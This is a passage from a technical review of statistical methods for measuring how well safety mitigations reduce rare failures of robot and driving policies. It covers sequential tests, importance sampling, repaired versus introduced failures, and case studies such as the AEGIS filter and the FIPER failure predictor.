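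For claims about new objects, Abuelsamen counts objects instead of trials, and estimates that a confidence interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires about 93 objects. Repeating trials on the same object is still useful when chance affects the outcome, as it did in Fan and colleagues' repeated bowl task.

Trials can also affect one another directly. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, a robot does a series of jobs without a reset, so a part it drops in one job may be in the way during the next. The independent unit is then the whole run rather than each job.

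McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs of runs are independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) compares a robot policy with and without an intervention, using three pairs of runs for each scene. Treating the three pairs as independent can make the p-value too small, so the paper relies on intervals from a cluster bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws a random sample of scenes with replacement, keeping all the runs from each scene together, and recalculates the difference each time. The spread of the results then reflects the number of scenes.

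### Stopping early and sequential tests

Checking results as they come in and stopping when they look good makes a policy that should fail more likely to pass. GS and colleagues suggest adding rollouts only while a policy still has a realistic chance of passing, but give no correction for the repeated checks. Suppose an evaluator passes a policy if it has no failures in 45 rollouts, and otherwise checks again at 77, 105 and 132 rollouts using the limits in their table. A policy with a true failure rate of 5% then has about a 20% chance of passing, twice the intended 10%.

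Restarting the count after each failure is worse, because a policy that fails 10% of the time will eventually complete 45 consecutive rollouts without a failure, after about 1,100 rollouts on average.

Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results after every trial without raising the false-positive rate. In one type, the evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the mitigation makes no difference. After each trial, the stake grows by half if only the baseline failed, shrinks by half if only the mitigated policy failed, and otherwise doesn't change. If the claim is true, the stake stays the same on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20.

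With these stakes, eight disagreements in a row in favour of the mitigation are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. A one-sided test with the number of trials fixed in advance would need five. Being able to stop at any time therefore requires more disagreements, which take many trials to collect when failures are rare, but a large difference can still end the test early. An evaluator who stops early should report a confidence sequence, an interval designed to remain valid at every possible stopping point, instead of a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval.

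Snyder and colleagues developed sequential tests for comparing robot policies, using yes-or-no outcomes in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) and graded scores in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). The later paper compares several policies using data from RoboArena, a shared evaluation of robots at different institutions. With yes-or-no outcomes, their most efficient test used 1,979 trials but couldn't separate two of the policies. With partial credit from the same rollouts, the newer test separated all the policies in fewer trials. According to Abuelsamen, one difference that took 80 trials to establish with yes-or-no outcomes took 18 with a graded score.

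These savings may not apply to catastrophic failures. Partial credit measures how much of a task the robot completed, and a policy that completes more of the task may also break more glasses. A graded safety measure, such as the peak force or the closest distance to a person, could shorten a test, but only if it predicts catastrophic failures.

### When deployment differs from the test

A confidence interval applies only to the situations from which the evaluator drew the trials. Badithela and colleagues explicitly assume that the test environments are independent draws from the distribution of interest. Corsi and colleagues ran their robot in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres, so the 15.3% limit doesn't apply to a busy hospital corridor.

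More trials don't solve this problem. In one of GS and colleagues' simulated navigation tasks, a policy failed in 2.87% of 10,000 rollouts, with an upper confidence limit of 3.28%. When they added random noise to the policy's sensor readings, at a level of 5% of each reading's range, it failed in 38.9% of rollouts.

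## Targeted sampling for rare failures

Even a mediocre policy can fail too rarely for random testing to measure its failure rate efficiently. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000 for a simulated four-legged robot. At that rate, there is one failure per 2,800 rollouts on average, and a test of that many rollouts has a 37% chance of showing none. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 failures, or 280,000 rollouts. Detecting that a mitigation has halved the rate, with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, takes about 130,000 rollouts each of the original and mitigated policies.

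In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean that safety-critical events are rare among situations with very many variables. Almost every random rollout ends safely and adds little information, so evaluators use importance sampling.

### How importance sampling works

The evaluator starts with the nominal distribution, the mix of scenarios expected in ordinary use. P(x) is the probability of scenario x in that mix. The evaluator then chooses a second mix, the proposal distribution q(x), in which dangerous scenarios are more common, draws n scenarios from it and runs the policy in each. Every failure counts with a weight w that undoes the oversampling:

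estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ, where w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

As before, c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Over many repetitions, the estimate averages out to the true rate, as long as q assigns nonzero probability to every scenario in which the policy can fail.

Suppose the glass is in the arm's path in 1% of ordinary scenarios, and the arm breaks it in 3% of those scenarios and 0.006% of the rest. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.03 + 0.99 × 0.00006, or about 3.6 in 10,000. If the evaluator splits 10,000 rollouts equally between the two types, the weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for blocked scenarios and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for clear ones. The arm should break about 150 glasses in the blocked scenarios and 0.3 in the clear ones. The weighted sum is 150 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.98, or about 3.6, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate.

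The choice of q doesn't change the average result, but it does change the number of rollouts needed.

| Share of blocked scenarios in the test | Weight, blocked | Weight, clear | Rollouts for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random testing) | 1 | 1 | 278,000 |
| 18% | 0.054 | 1.21 | 68,000 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1.98 | 96,000 |
| 95% | 0.011 | 19.8 | 913,000 |

Making 95% of the tested scenarios blocked ones is worse than random testing. A sixth of all breakages happen in clear scenarios, and the evaluator would rarely see one of these, but each one seen would count almost 20 times as much as in random testing. If the arm never broke a glass in clear scenarios, the evaluator could test only blocked ones and would need about a hundredth as many rollouts as with random testing.

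Uesato and colleagues prove that the best proposal samples each scenario x in proportion to P(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure in that scenario. The 18% in the table comes from this rule. The square root appears because chance also affects the outcome. If the scenario alone determined the outcome, the best proposal would sample only scenarios that fail.

### A predictor trained on weaker policies

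The evaluator doesn't know f(x) in advance. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict it, but the finished humanoid fell too rarely to provide examples. Running it for as many episodes as its entire training took, fewer than 300,000, would have produced only two or three falls. So they used records from training, when the policy was weaker and fell more often. The network's inputs were the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the policy's actions, and it learned to predict whether the humanoid would fall. For the simulated car, the shape of the track replaced the starting pose.

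To find a failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses (or 1,000 tracks) from the nominal distribution, ran only the one to which the predictor assigned the highest risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew scenarios from the same distribution, ran each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and weighted the failures to correct for this selection.

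| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five separately trained policies. For each policy, Uesato and colleagues also calculated the factor by which the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure. The median factor was 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. The speedups were smaller, at 27 times for the car and 61 times for the humanoid, because they include the time spent training the predictor.

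A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. This method found no failures in one of the five humanoid policies, because that policy had learned to handle those starting poses without becoming safe in general.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

The predictor reduced the work of estimating the failure rate by a factor of about 15 for the car and 34 for the humanoid, far less than it reduced the work of finding a failure. The two tasks require different sampling. The fastest way to find a failure is to run the most dangerous scenario repeatedly, but this doesn't measure how often the policy fails in other scenarios. An estimate of the rate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes to it.

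The estimates in the table are also coarse. They had a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate, which Uesato and colleagues measured separately with millions of random episodes. A threefold error in the estimate from either before or after a mitigation could make an ineffective mitigation appear to cut failures by two thirds.

A coarse estimate can still help an evaluator choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. Random testing had found no falls in 36 of them by the end of the evaluation, so it couldn't rank those 36. With the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as robust as the one they chose using random testing. Robustness rose and fell during training, so the last version wasn't necessarily the safest.

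A failure search, such as ScenePilot's, is enough for debugging a policy or collecting examples for retraining, but not for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### When weak and strong policies fail differently

The predictor works only if earlier versions of the policy fail in similar situations to the finished one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the finished policy fails in entirely new ways. The predictor needs to identify which scenarios are more dangerous than others, but it doesn't have to get the overall level of risk right. If it overestimates the risk of every scenario tenfold, the relative sampling frequencies stay the same and the error cancels out in the weights.

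This assumption is especially doubtful after a mitigation. Suppose early versions of the arm mostly drop slippery bowls, and engineers retrain it until it holds them securely. The remaining failures are broken glasses, but a predictor trained on the old records still assigns most tests to slippery bowls. The few tests with a glass in the way will usually show no failure, so the estimated rate will usually be too low and the retraining will look more effective than it was.

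Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the targeted ones. The evaluator uses the random tests' result if they find several failures, and the targeted estimate if they don't. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It protects against a bad predictor only when failures are common enough for random testing to find them.

### Accelerated driving tests

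A driving scenario changes as other road users move, so the evaluator has to choose their actions throughout the rollout. Feng, Yan and colleagues began by simulating ordinary motorway traffic in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). They used recordings of drivers in Michigan to calculate how often a driver in a given situation changes lanes or accelerates by a given amount. The simulation samples each car's action from 33 options at those frequencies.

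Feng, Yan and colleagues then made some of these actions more dangerous. The weight of a whole rollout is the product of the weights of all its actions, so small changes to many actions can produce extreme weights. If each of 100 actions contributes a factor of 1.1, the product is almost 14,000. They therefore altered only the car that posed the greatest challenge, and only at critical moments. All other actions kept their natural probabilities and so contributed a factor of 1. This simplification is reasonable for crashes because about 91.5% of fatal injuries on US roads in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles. In simulated motorway driving, the method cut the number of tests by several orders of magnitude.

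The 2021 method relied partly on hand-designed rules to decide which car to alter and when. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make that decision. Its reward penalises crashes with large weights, because large weights make the estimate unstable. Most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash, so the team removed them from the training data and joined up the rest. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned from what remained, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

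The basic test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% (at 90% confidence) took 190 million tests in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold.

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Share of tests with a crash | 1.58 in 10 million | 3.21 in 1,000 |
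| Approximate number of crashes | 37 | 10,100 |

The tested car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic as in natural traffic, and after weighting, the estimated crash rate was close to the natural one. This is good evidence that the method has no large bias in this setting. But the reference rate is based on 37 crashes, so it could be off by about a third, and comparisons of individual crash types use even fewer.

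Feng, Sun and colleagues also used the method on two test tracks, where a real Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic. Nobody could run 20 million tests on a track to check the results. The precision figure is calculated from the same small sample as the estimate, so it wouldn't account for any type of crash those tests missed.

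The tested car can crash more and more often during training while the final estimate of its crash rate is still too low. This happened in one variant, where the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself. Training on data from a fixed traffic policy, which kept exploring a wider range of actions, gave the correct rate.

### From testing to training

The same group later used targeted sampling to improve the driving policy itself (He, Tian and colleagues, *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*, 2026). They say the method chooses training scenarios by how much each would change the policy. It looks for avoidable crashes and near misses, keeps the informative moments, and simulates what would have happened if the car had acted differently. This produces a specialist policy that takes over from the normal one when the predicted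 risk is high.

University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) explains why the researchers added near misses. Training on a known problem can bring back another form of it or create a new one, which Henry Liu, one of the researchers, calls the seesaw problem. Near misses show how a car got through a dangerous situation, and in simulated tests they are about 1,000 times as common as crashes. The announcement reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at Mcity, the university's test track. It doesn't define that percentage or give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate the failure rates before and after training.

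A training set can overrepresent near misses indefinitely if this improves the policy. But to estimate how much the policy improved, evaluators still have to reweight the test scenarios to match how often they occur in ordinary traffic.

### Certifying a set of starting states

Engineers sometimes need an upper limit on the failure rate for a whole set of starting states. For example, they may have calculated the distances and speeds from which a car can brake in time. If the calculation assumes better brakes than the car has, the car will crash from some of those states. If engineers estimate the failure rate with importance sampling, they can't use the Clopper-Pearson limit, because a weighted outcome can take values other than 0 and 1.

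Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a limit for weighted outcomes. They first use a statistical model to locate the region where failures seem likely. They then draw a share α of the tests from that region and the rest from the nominal distribution. This guarantees that no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α), or 2 if half the tests come from each source. With confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

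weighted average + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where N is the number of tests and V is the variance of the weighted outcomes. In a simulated braking scenario, the calculated set assumed a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the car managed only 3. As the number of tests grew, the new limit approached the true failure rate faster than the ordinary binomial limit did.

The advantage appears only in large tests. With α = 0.5, 95% confidence and no failures, the last term of the new limit alone is about 17/N, whereas the ordinary zero-failure limit is 3/N. A rough calculation suggests that the new limit is tighter only when random testing would have produced about a hundred failures.

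### Failures caused by the policy's own randomness

Uesato and colleagues oversample dangerous starting situations, but rare failures can also come from the random draws that policies such as π0.5 make during a rollout. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study the risk from random draws in language models. They keep the input fixed and slightly change the model's parameters until the rare output becomes common. They then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the changed one.

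Tests of the method covered more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, counting the resources used to change the model. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller of the two models, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

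They didn't test the method on robots. It requires the probability of each output, which is hard to calculate for many policies that generate movements from random noise. An evaluator with access to such a policy could instead oversample unusual values of the noise, whose distribution is known, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

### Missed failure types

A proposal can find many failures and still miss the ones that matter most. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) simulated an F-16 jet whose automatic system has to pull it out of a dive while its sensors drift. The jet can fail by hitting the ground or stalling, and random testing gave a total failure rate of 6.11 in 10,000.

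Two samplers of a common type learned to cause only stalls, and underestimated the failure rate by 99.9% and 99.8% on average. Their results barely varied over 50 repetitions, so repeating the test wouldn't have exposed the error. The worse of the two used about 109,000 simulations on average. That many random simulations would have produced about 66 failures and a standard error of 12%. The samplers that Kruse and colleagues propose found both stalls and ground collisions, but still underestimated the rate by 49% and 64% on average.

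### A few huge weights and the effective sample size

Large weights cause trouble because a single failure can dominate the estimate. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted trials that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the actual number of trials when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. He, Tian and colleagues report an effective sample size of 12.44 for 50 trials on a physical robot arm.

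When estimating a failure rate, the evaluator should also calculate the effective sample size over the failures alone. The formula applied to all rollouts reflects how uneven the weights are, but not whether the small weights fall on the scenarios that fail. In the glass example, with equal shares of blocked and clear scenarios, 10,000 rollouts have an effective sample size of about 5,100 by that formula, yet they estimate the failure rate as precisely as 29,000 random ones.

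A high effective sample size can be falsely reassuring, even when it is calculated over failures alone. When 95% of the scenarios are blocked, a test of 10,000 rollouts has a 97% chance of containing no breakage in a clear scenario. The test then has about 285 breakages, all equally weighted, so the effective sample size is 285, but the estimate is a sixth too low. If one glass breaks in a clear scenario, the effective sample size drops to 1.3 and the estimate jumps to more than six times the true rate. A low effective sample size is a reason to distrust the estimate, but a high one doesn't mean the test has covered every type of failure.

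### An unknown nominal distribution

The weights also depend on P(x), which the evaluator often has to guess. If the evaluator assumes the glass is in the arm's path in 1% of scenarios but it is really there in 2%, the true failure rate is 6.6 in 10,000, not the estimated 3.6.

Even a nominal distribution based on extensive recordings covers only part of ordinary use. The 2021 driving data came from motorways in daylight, on dry roads, at speeds between 72 and 144 km/h. The 2023 tests vary the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues took starting poses from episodes in which another trained policy had stayed upright, so every pose was recoverable. The rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes applies to those poses. To estimate the rate for a warehouse robot, someone would first have to record how often it gets pushed, slips or carries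 an uneven load.

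## Counting mitigated failures and calculating the reduction

After measuring failure rates with and without a mitigation, an evaluator still has to decide which failures count as mitigated. The rate can fall because the robot works more safely, because it stops working, or because it now causes a kind of harm that nobody measured.

### What can happen when a mitigation intervenes

In a rollout where the arm would have knocked over the glass on its way to the cabinet, a filter can change the outcome in several ways, and common metrics classify them differently. The safe-success rate in the table is the share of rollouts that complete the task without a collision.

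| Outcome with the filter | By collision rate | By safe-success rate | By peak force on the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm goes round the glass and delivers the bowl | mitigated | mitigated | mitigated |
| The arm stops in front of the glass | mitigated | not mitigated | mitigated |
| The arm brushes the glass gently and delivers the bowl | not mitigated | not mitigated | partly mitigated |
| The arm delivers the bowl, which falls off the cabinet after the recording ends | mitigated | mitigated | mitigated |
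| The arm swerves round the glass and spills soup from the bowl | mitigated | mitigated | mitigated |

The collision rate treats four of these outcomes as equally good, although most owners would be happy only with the first. To catch delayed harm, *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulation running for five seconds after the robot completes its task and checks whether anything slides, tips or falls. A change in the kind of harm is harder to catch, because the evaluator has to think of the new kind in advance. For example, the collision guard in VLN-SAFE replaced long pushes against a wall with several short bumps.

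A mitigation can also cause harm in a rollout that would have been safe without it. For example, the arm might hit a vase while swerving to avoid a glass that was never in its way.

### Repaired and introduced failures

To find introduced failures, the evaluator runs every scenario with and without the mitigation and sorts the pairs into four groups. Here is an invented example with 1,000 scenarios.

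| | Safe with the filter | Fails with the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without the filter | 90 repaired | 10 unchanged failures | 100 |
| Safe without the filter | 850 unchanged safe | 50 introduced | 900 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Failures fall from 100 to 60, a relative reduction of 40%. A filter that repaired 40 failures and introduced none would achieve the same reduction. The filter in the table may be the more promising design, since it repairs 90% of the original failures and engineers may be able to remove the cause of the new ones. Until they do, it causes failures in 50 scenarios that the robot handled safely without the filter. It does more harm than good if the repaired failures are broken glasses and the introduced ones are burns.

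Published results include both repaired failures and new ones. On the simulated benchmark RoboTwin, a policy from He, Tian and colleagues repaired 19 failures and introduced eight. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes four attempts to fix a policy by editing about 6,000 of its 3.35 billion parameters. According to the paper, the first three either barely changed the robot's movements or caused new misses, but the fourth raised success on 200 new scenes from 56.5% to 70.5%.

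Some of the changes in such a table are due to chance. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports an edit to a policy's gripper control that left success on a stacking task at 27 out of 64, with 12 failures repaired and 12 introduced. The edit may have had no effect, because outcomes differed in 38% of pairs, which is within the range of 28% to 58% for repeat runs of an unchanged policy on the same random seeds. In one of these repeats, the same policy succeeded 14 times out of 16 in one run and 8 times out of 16 in the other. The p-value for that difference was 3.1%, which would normally count as significant.

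Other set-ups are more repeatable. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), two runs of one policy had different outcomes on 46 of 675 shared seeds, or 7%. An evaluator can measure this noise by running the baseline twice and building the same four-way table from the two runs.

Rerunning only the failed rollouts overstates a mitigation's benefit. If the arm hits the glass half the time in some scenario, half of the recorded failures there would not recur on a second try, even without a fix. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* found that in the one task out of four where its correction method helped, about two thirds of the apparent rescues were rollouts that the original policy would have completed anyway. The paper recommends running a few hundred paired episodes in the same scenes, including a placebo intervention with no corrective content.

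### How the AEGIS filter changes a movement

AEGIS, by Hu and colleagues, is a safety layer for π0.5. It first sends the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot. An object detector locates that object in the image, and depth readings from two viewpoints give its position in space. AEGIS removes stray readings and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, surrounds the gripper.

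At every step, π0.5 proposes a movement, and AEGIS replaces it with the movement u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

Here u_policy is the proposed movement and h is the gap between the two ellipsoids. The constraint lets the gap shrink by at most ten times its current size per second. With 5 centimetres left, for example, the gripper may approach at up to 50 cm/s. A gripper heading straight for the glass at 20 cm/s therefore keeps its speed until the gap is 2 centimetres, then slows down. If the proposed movement already satisfies the constraint, AEGIS does not change it.

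The calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step, or 2% of the control cycle. It is fast partly because AEGIS doesn't plan a route to the goal, so the arm can get stuck in front of the glass if the policy keeps steering towards it. *VLPSA* points out that filters that protect only the gripper don't protect the object it carries, so the bowl can still hit the glass.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on all 1,600 SafeLIBERO rollouts in two settings. In the translational setting, the robot controls only the gripper's position, which suits SafeLIBERO because most of its tasks involve reaching down from above. In the full-action setting, the robot also controls the gripper's orientation.

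| | Translational, π0.5 alone | Translational, with AEGIS | Full action, π0.5 alone | Full action, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-free, all tasks | 18.7% | 77.9% | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task success, all tasks | 50.9% | 68.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Collision-free, longest tasks | 12.8% | 79.6% | 16.5% | 59.8% |
| Task success, longest tasks | 35.8% | 43.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that the published benchmark code counts a collision as soon as the obstacle's shifts along the three axes add up to more than 1 millimetre. If AEGIS kept a glass from toppling but the robot still nudged it by 2 millimetres, the rollout would still count as a collision.

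### Three ways to state one result

In the translational setting, the share of rollouts without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%, so the share with a collision fell from 81.3% to 22.1%. This is a fourfold rise in collision-free rollouts, a gain of 59.2 percentage points, and a 73% reduction in collisions.

How many times the collision-free rate can increase depends on the baseline. If π0.5 had avoided collisions half the time, even a perfect filter could only have doubled the rate, so a fourfold increase does not mean that the arm became four times as safe. Small errors in a low baseline also change the ratio substantially. For a second policy, OpenVLA-OFT, Hu and colleagues report an average collision-free rate of 5.7% in the full-action setting, although their rates for the four task groups average 11.3%. The 68.9% rate for AEGIS is twelve times the first figure and six times the second.

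The gain of 59.2 percentage points is the most concrete of the three statements. It means that about 59 fewer of every 100 rollouts on these cluttered tables contained a collision. The gain could be much smaller in a home. If an arm there hits something in only 1% of rollouts, it can't improve by more than one percentage point.

The 73% cut is easier to compare across settings, but readers may conclude from it that most of the danger is gone, although the arm still hit something in more than a fifth of rollouts. It is also a net figure, so AEGIS may have caused some collisions while preventing others. Hu and colleagues report only overall rates, so the filter could have introduced collisions in anywhere from zero to 18.7% of all rollouts, the share that was safe without it. The upper end is very unlikely, but a much smaller number would matter in ordinary use.

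Suppose AEGIS causes a collision in 1% of the rollouts that would otherwise have been safe. On SafeLIBERO, this adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the collision rate, because few rollouts were safe without AEGIS. In a home where the arm collides in 1% of rollouts without AEGIS, adding it would prevent nearly three quarters of those collisions, leaving them in about 0.27% of rollouts. But it would cause new collisions in 0.99% of rollouts, so the total collision rate would rise by about a quarter, to 1.26%.

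### Avoiding the collision without finishing the task

Task success also rose on average in both settings, which Hu and colleagues attribute to fewer toppled obstacles hiding the target. On the longest tasks in the full-action setting, however, success fell by 8 points while collisions fell by 43.3 points, or about one task lost for every five collisions avoided. Some of these tasks were probably lost because the policy behaves erratically at unfamiliar heights.

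The share of rollouts that completed the task without a collision can't be calculated from separate collision and success rates. For the longest tasks in the full-action setting, that share could be anywhere between 6% and 46%. Later papers reran AEGIS on SafeLIBERO and measured this share. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, 49.8% of rollouts completed the task without a collision, and 19.5% avoided a collision but didn't complete the task. Another 15.1% completed the task but had a collision, and the remaining 15.6% had a collision and didn't complete the task. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found similar shares, with 47.2% of rollouts completing the task without a collision. In both reruns, more than a quarter of the collision-free rollouts didn't complete the task.

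The loss can be larger with a different policy. *DetAug* (2026) tested AEGIS with a policy that receives object positions directly from the simulator. AEGIS avoided most collisions, but task success was low and many rollouts timed out because the policy failed to get around the obstacle.

### A fallback controller that tipped the glassware

Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, added a fallback controller to a simulated arm that handles glassware in a chemistry laboratory, in case the arm gets stuck. Five, ten or fifteen neural networks each output a movement, and the arm carries out the average. If the outputs differ strongly for most of a short period, a slower rule-based controller finishes the task. The paper counts a dropped object or a tilt of more than 45° as a safety violation.

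The results for lifting a vial or beaker show how a fallback can introduce harm. With ten networks and no fallback, the arm succeeded in 93.0% of 300 episodes and never broke a safety rule. Its failures were mostly timeouts in which it never grasped the object. With the fallback set to take over only at very high disagreement, success rose to 99.3%, but the arm broke a safety rule in 0.7% of episodes (two in 300). An evaluator would report a 90% reduction if they counted failed tasks, but an increase from zero if they counted safety violations.

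With five networks and the same setting, success rose from 83.3% to 96.3%, and violations rose from 1.7% to 3.7%. These increases are small enough to be due to chance. But Jones and colleagues also saw the fallback cause harm by tipping the object, because the switch sometimes happened at a bad moment. When they set the fallback to take over at lower levels of disagreement, ten networks again had no violations and succeeded in 96.3% of episodes.

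In a harder task, placing a vial in a rack, the fallback raised the success rate with ten networks from 55.0% to as much as 67.3% but didn't make the arm safer. A vial released at an angle topples out of the rack, and no controller can undo that. Sometimes the vial was slightly out of place while the networks' outputs still agreed, so the fallback never took over.

### Safety prompts that reduced unsafe successes

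Changing the instruction is the easiest mitigation to try, and Luo and colleagues tested it on four policies in 97 simulated tasks. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a white bottle is standing on the can. The general prompt adds a request to complete the task safely. The specific prompt says that the can supports the bottle and that the robot must not move the can until the bottle is somewhere safe.

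| Prompt | Task success | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Rollouts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7% | 9.8% | 23.9% | 69.7% |
| General reminder | 33.7% | 10.1% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| Specific warning | 22.0% | 5.9% | 16.1% | 71.6% |

The general reminder had almost no effect. The specific warning cut unsafe successes by a third, which would look like a successful mitigation if unsafe successes were the only metric. But safe successes fell by 40% and violations became slightly more common, so the drop was mostly due to the robots completing fewer tasks.

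With the specific warning, violations in the final state, such as an object left near an edge, fell from 52.1% to 45.7% of rollouts on the relevant tasks, but violations during the movement rose from 67.9% to 77.9%. Final-state violations may have fallen partly because fewer rollouts got as far as placing the object. Luo and colleagues suggest the same explanation for GR00T, which had the lowest rate of final-state violations with the ordinary prompt but completed only 10.6% of all tasks.

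These results agree with the earlier tests by Huang and colleagues, in which a long list of safety rules made GR00T complete far fewer tasks. Neither test shows whether policies fail to understand safety instructions or perform badly when given any long instruction. Testing them with harmless added text of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

### Why a warning is not a mitigation

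Some systems predict failures without acting on them. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called FIPER, for policies that generate movements from random noise. FIPER measures how much the camera images and other inputs differ from those in successful rollouts, and how widely the policy's possible next movements are scattered. It normally raises an alarm when both measures stay high for a short period.

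Römer and colleagues tested different alarm rules on five tasks, two of them with physical robots. The last two columns below assume a policy that fails in 5% of rollouts and a robot that stops safely and in time at every alarm.

| Alarm rule | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Average alarm time, as share of the time limit | Failures left | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% | 0.45% | 62% |
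| Both signals, strict threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% | 1.4% | 80% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% | 0.35% | 41% |

The first rule reduces failures by 91%, but for every failure it avoids, the robot abandons about seven tasks that it would have completed. That may be acceptable if the failure is spilling boiling water on a person, but not if it is dropping a sponge. Many of the test rollouts used deliberately altered scenes, so false alarms may be less common in familiar ones.

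The assumption that the robot stops in time is generous. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) counts a detection as correct if the alarm comes at any point in a rollout that fails, even after the glass has broken. To prevent harm, the system has to detect the problem and respond before the harm occurs. In SAFE-CHEM, the networks have to disagree in at least eight of the last nine or ten control steps, which takes about 0.15 seconds. An arm moving at 20 cm/s travels 3 centimetres in that time, before the fallback acts. Agia notes that erratic movements need a fast response, while the response to a stalled robot can be slower.

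A detector can also score well with alarms that would be useless in practice. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict failure from a VLA's internal activity, using extra rollouts with distracting objects and reworded instructions. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures that trigger an alarm. In tests of the policy π0 on a physical arm, their method raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54. Raising an alarm in every rollout would have scored 0.73, but a robot that stopped at every alarm would then do no work. In the other three tests, their method scored higher than a constant alarm would have. They leave human intervention in response to the alarms for future work.

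A timely alarm helps little if the robot has no safe response. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested several policies in situations where a rollout had gone off course. The best single policy recovered in 59.5% of them on RoboTwin and 64.4% on LIBERO. Nearly every situation was recoverable by at least one policy, but no single policy was a reliable fallback. If a detector flags 91% of failures in time and the fallback recovers from 60% of those, together they prevent only about 55% of failures.

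### Costs to report with a reduction

The most basic drawback of a mitigation is lost task success. The evaluator can count it in the same way as introduced failures, by finding the scenarios that the robot completed only without the mitigation. An average can hide this loss, as it did for AEGIS on the longest tasks.

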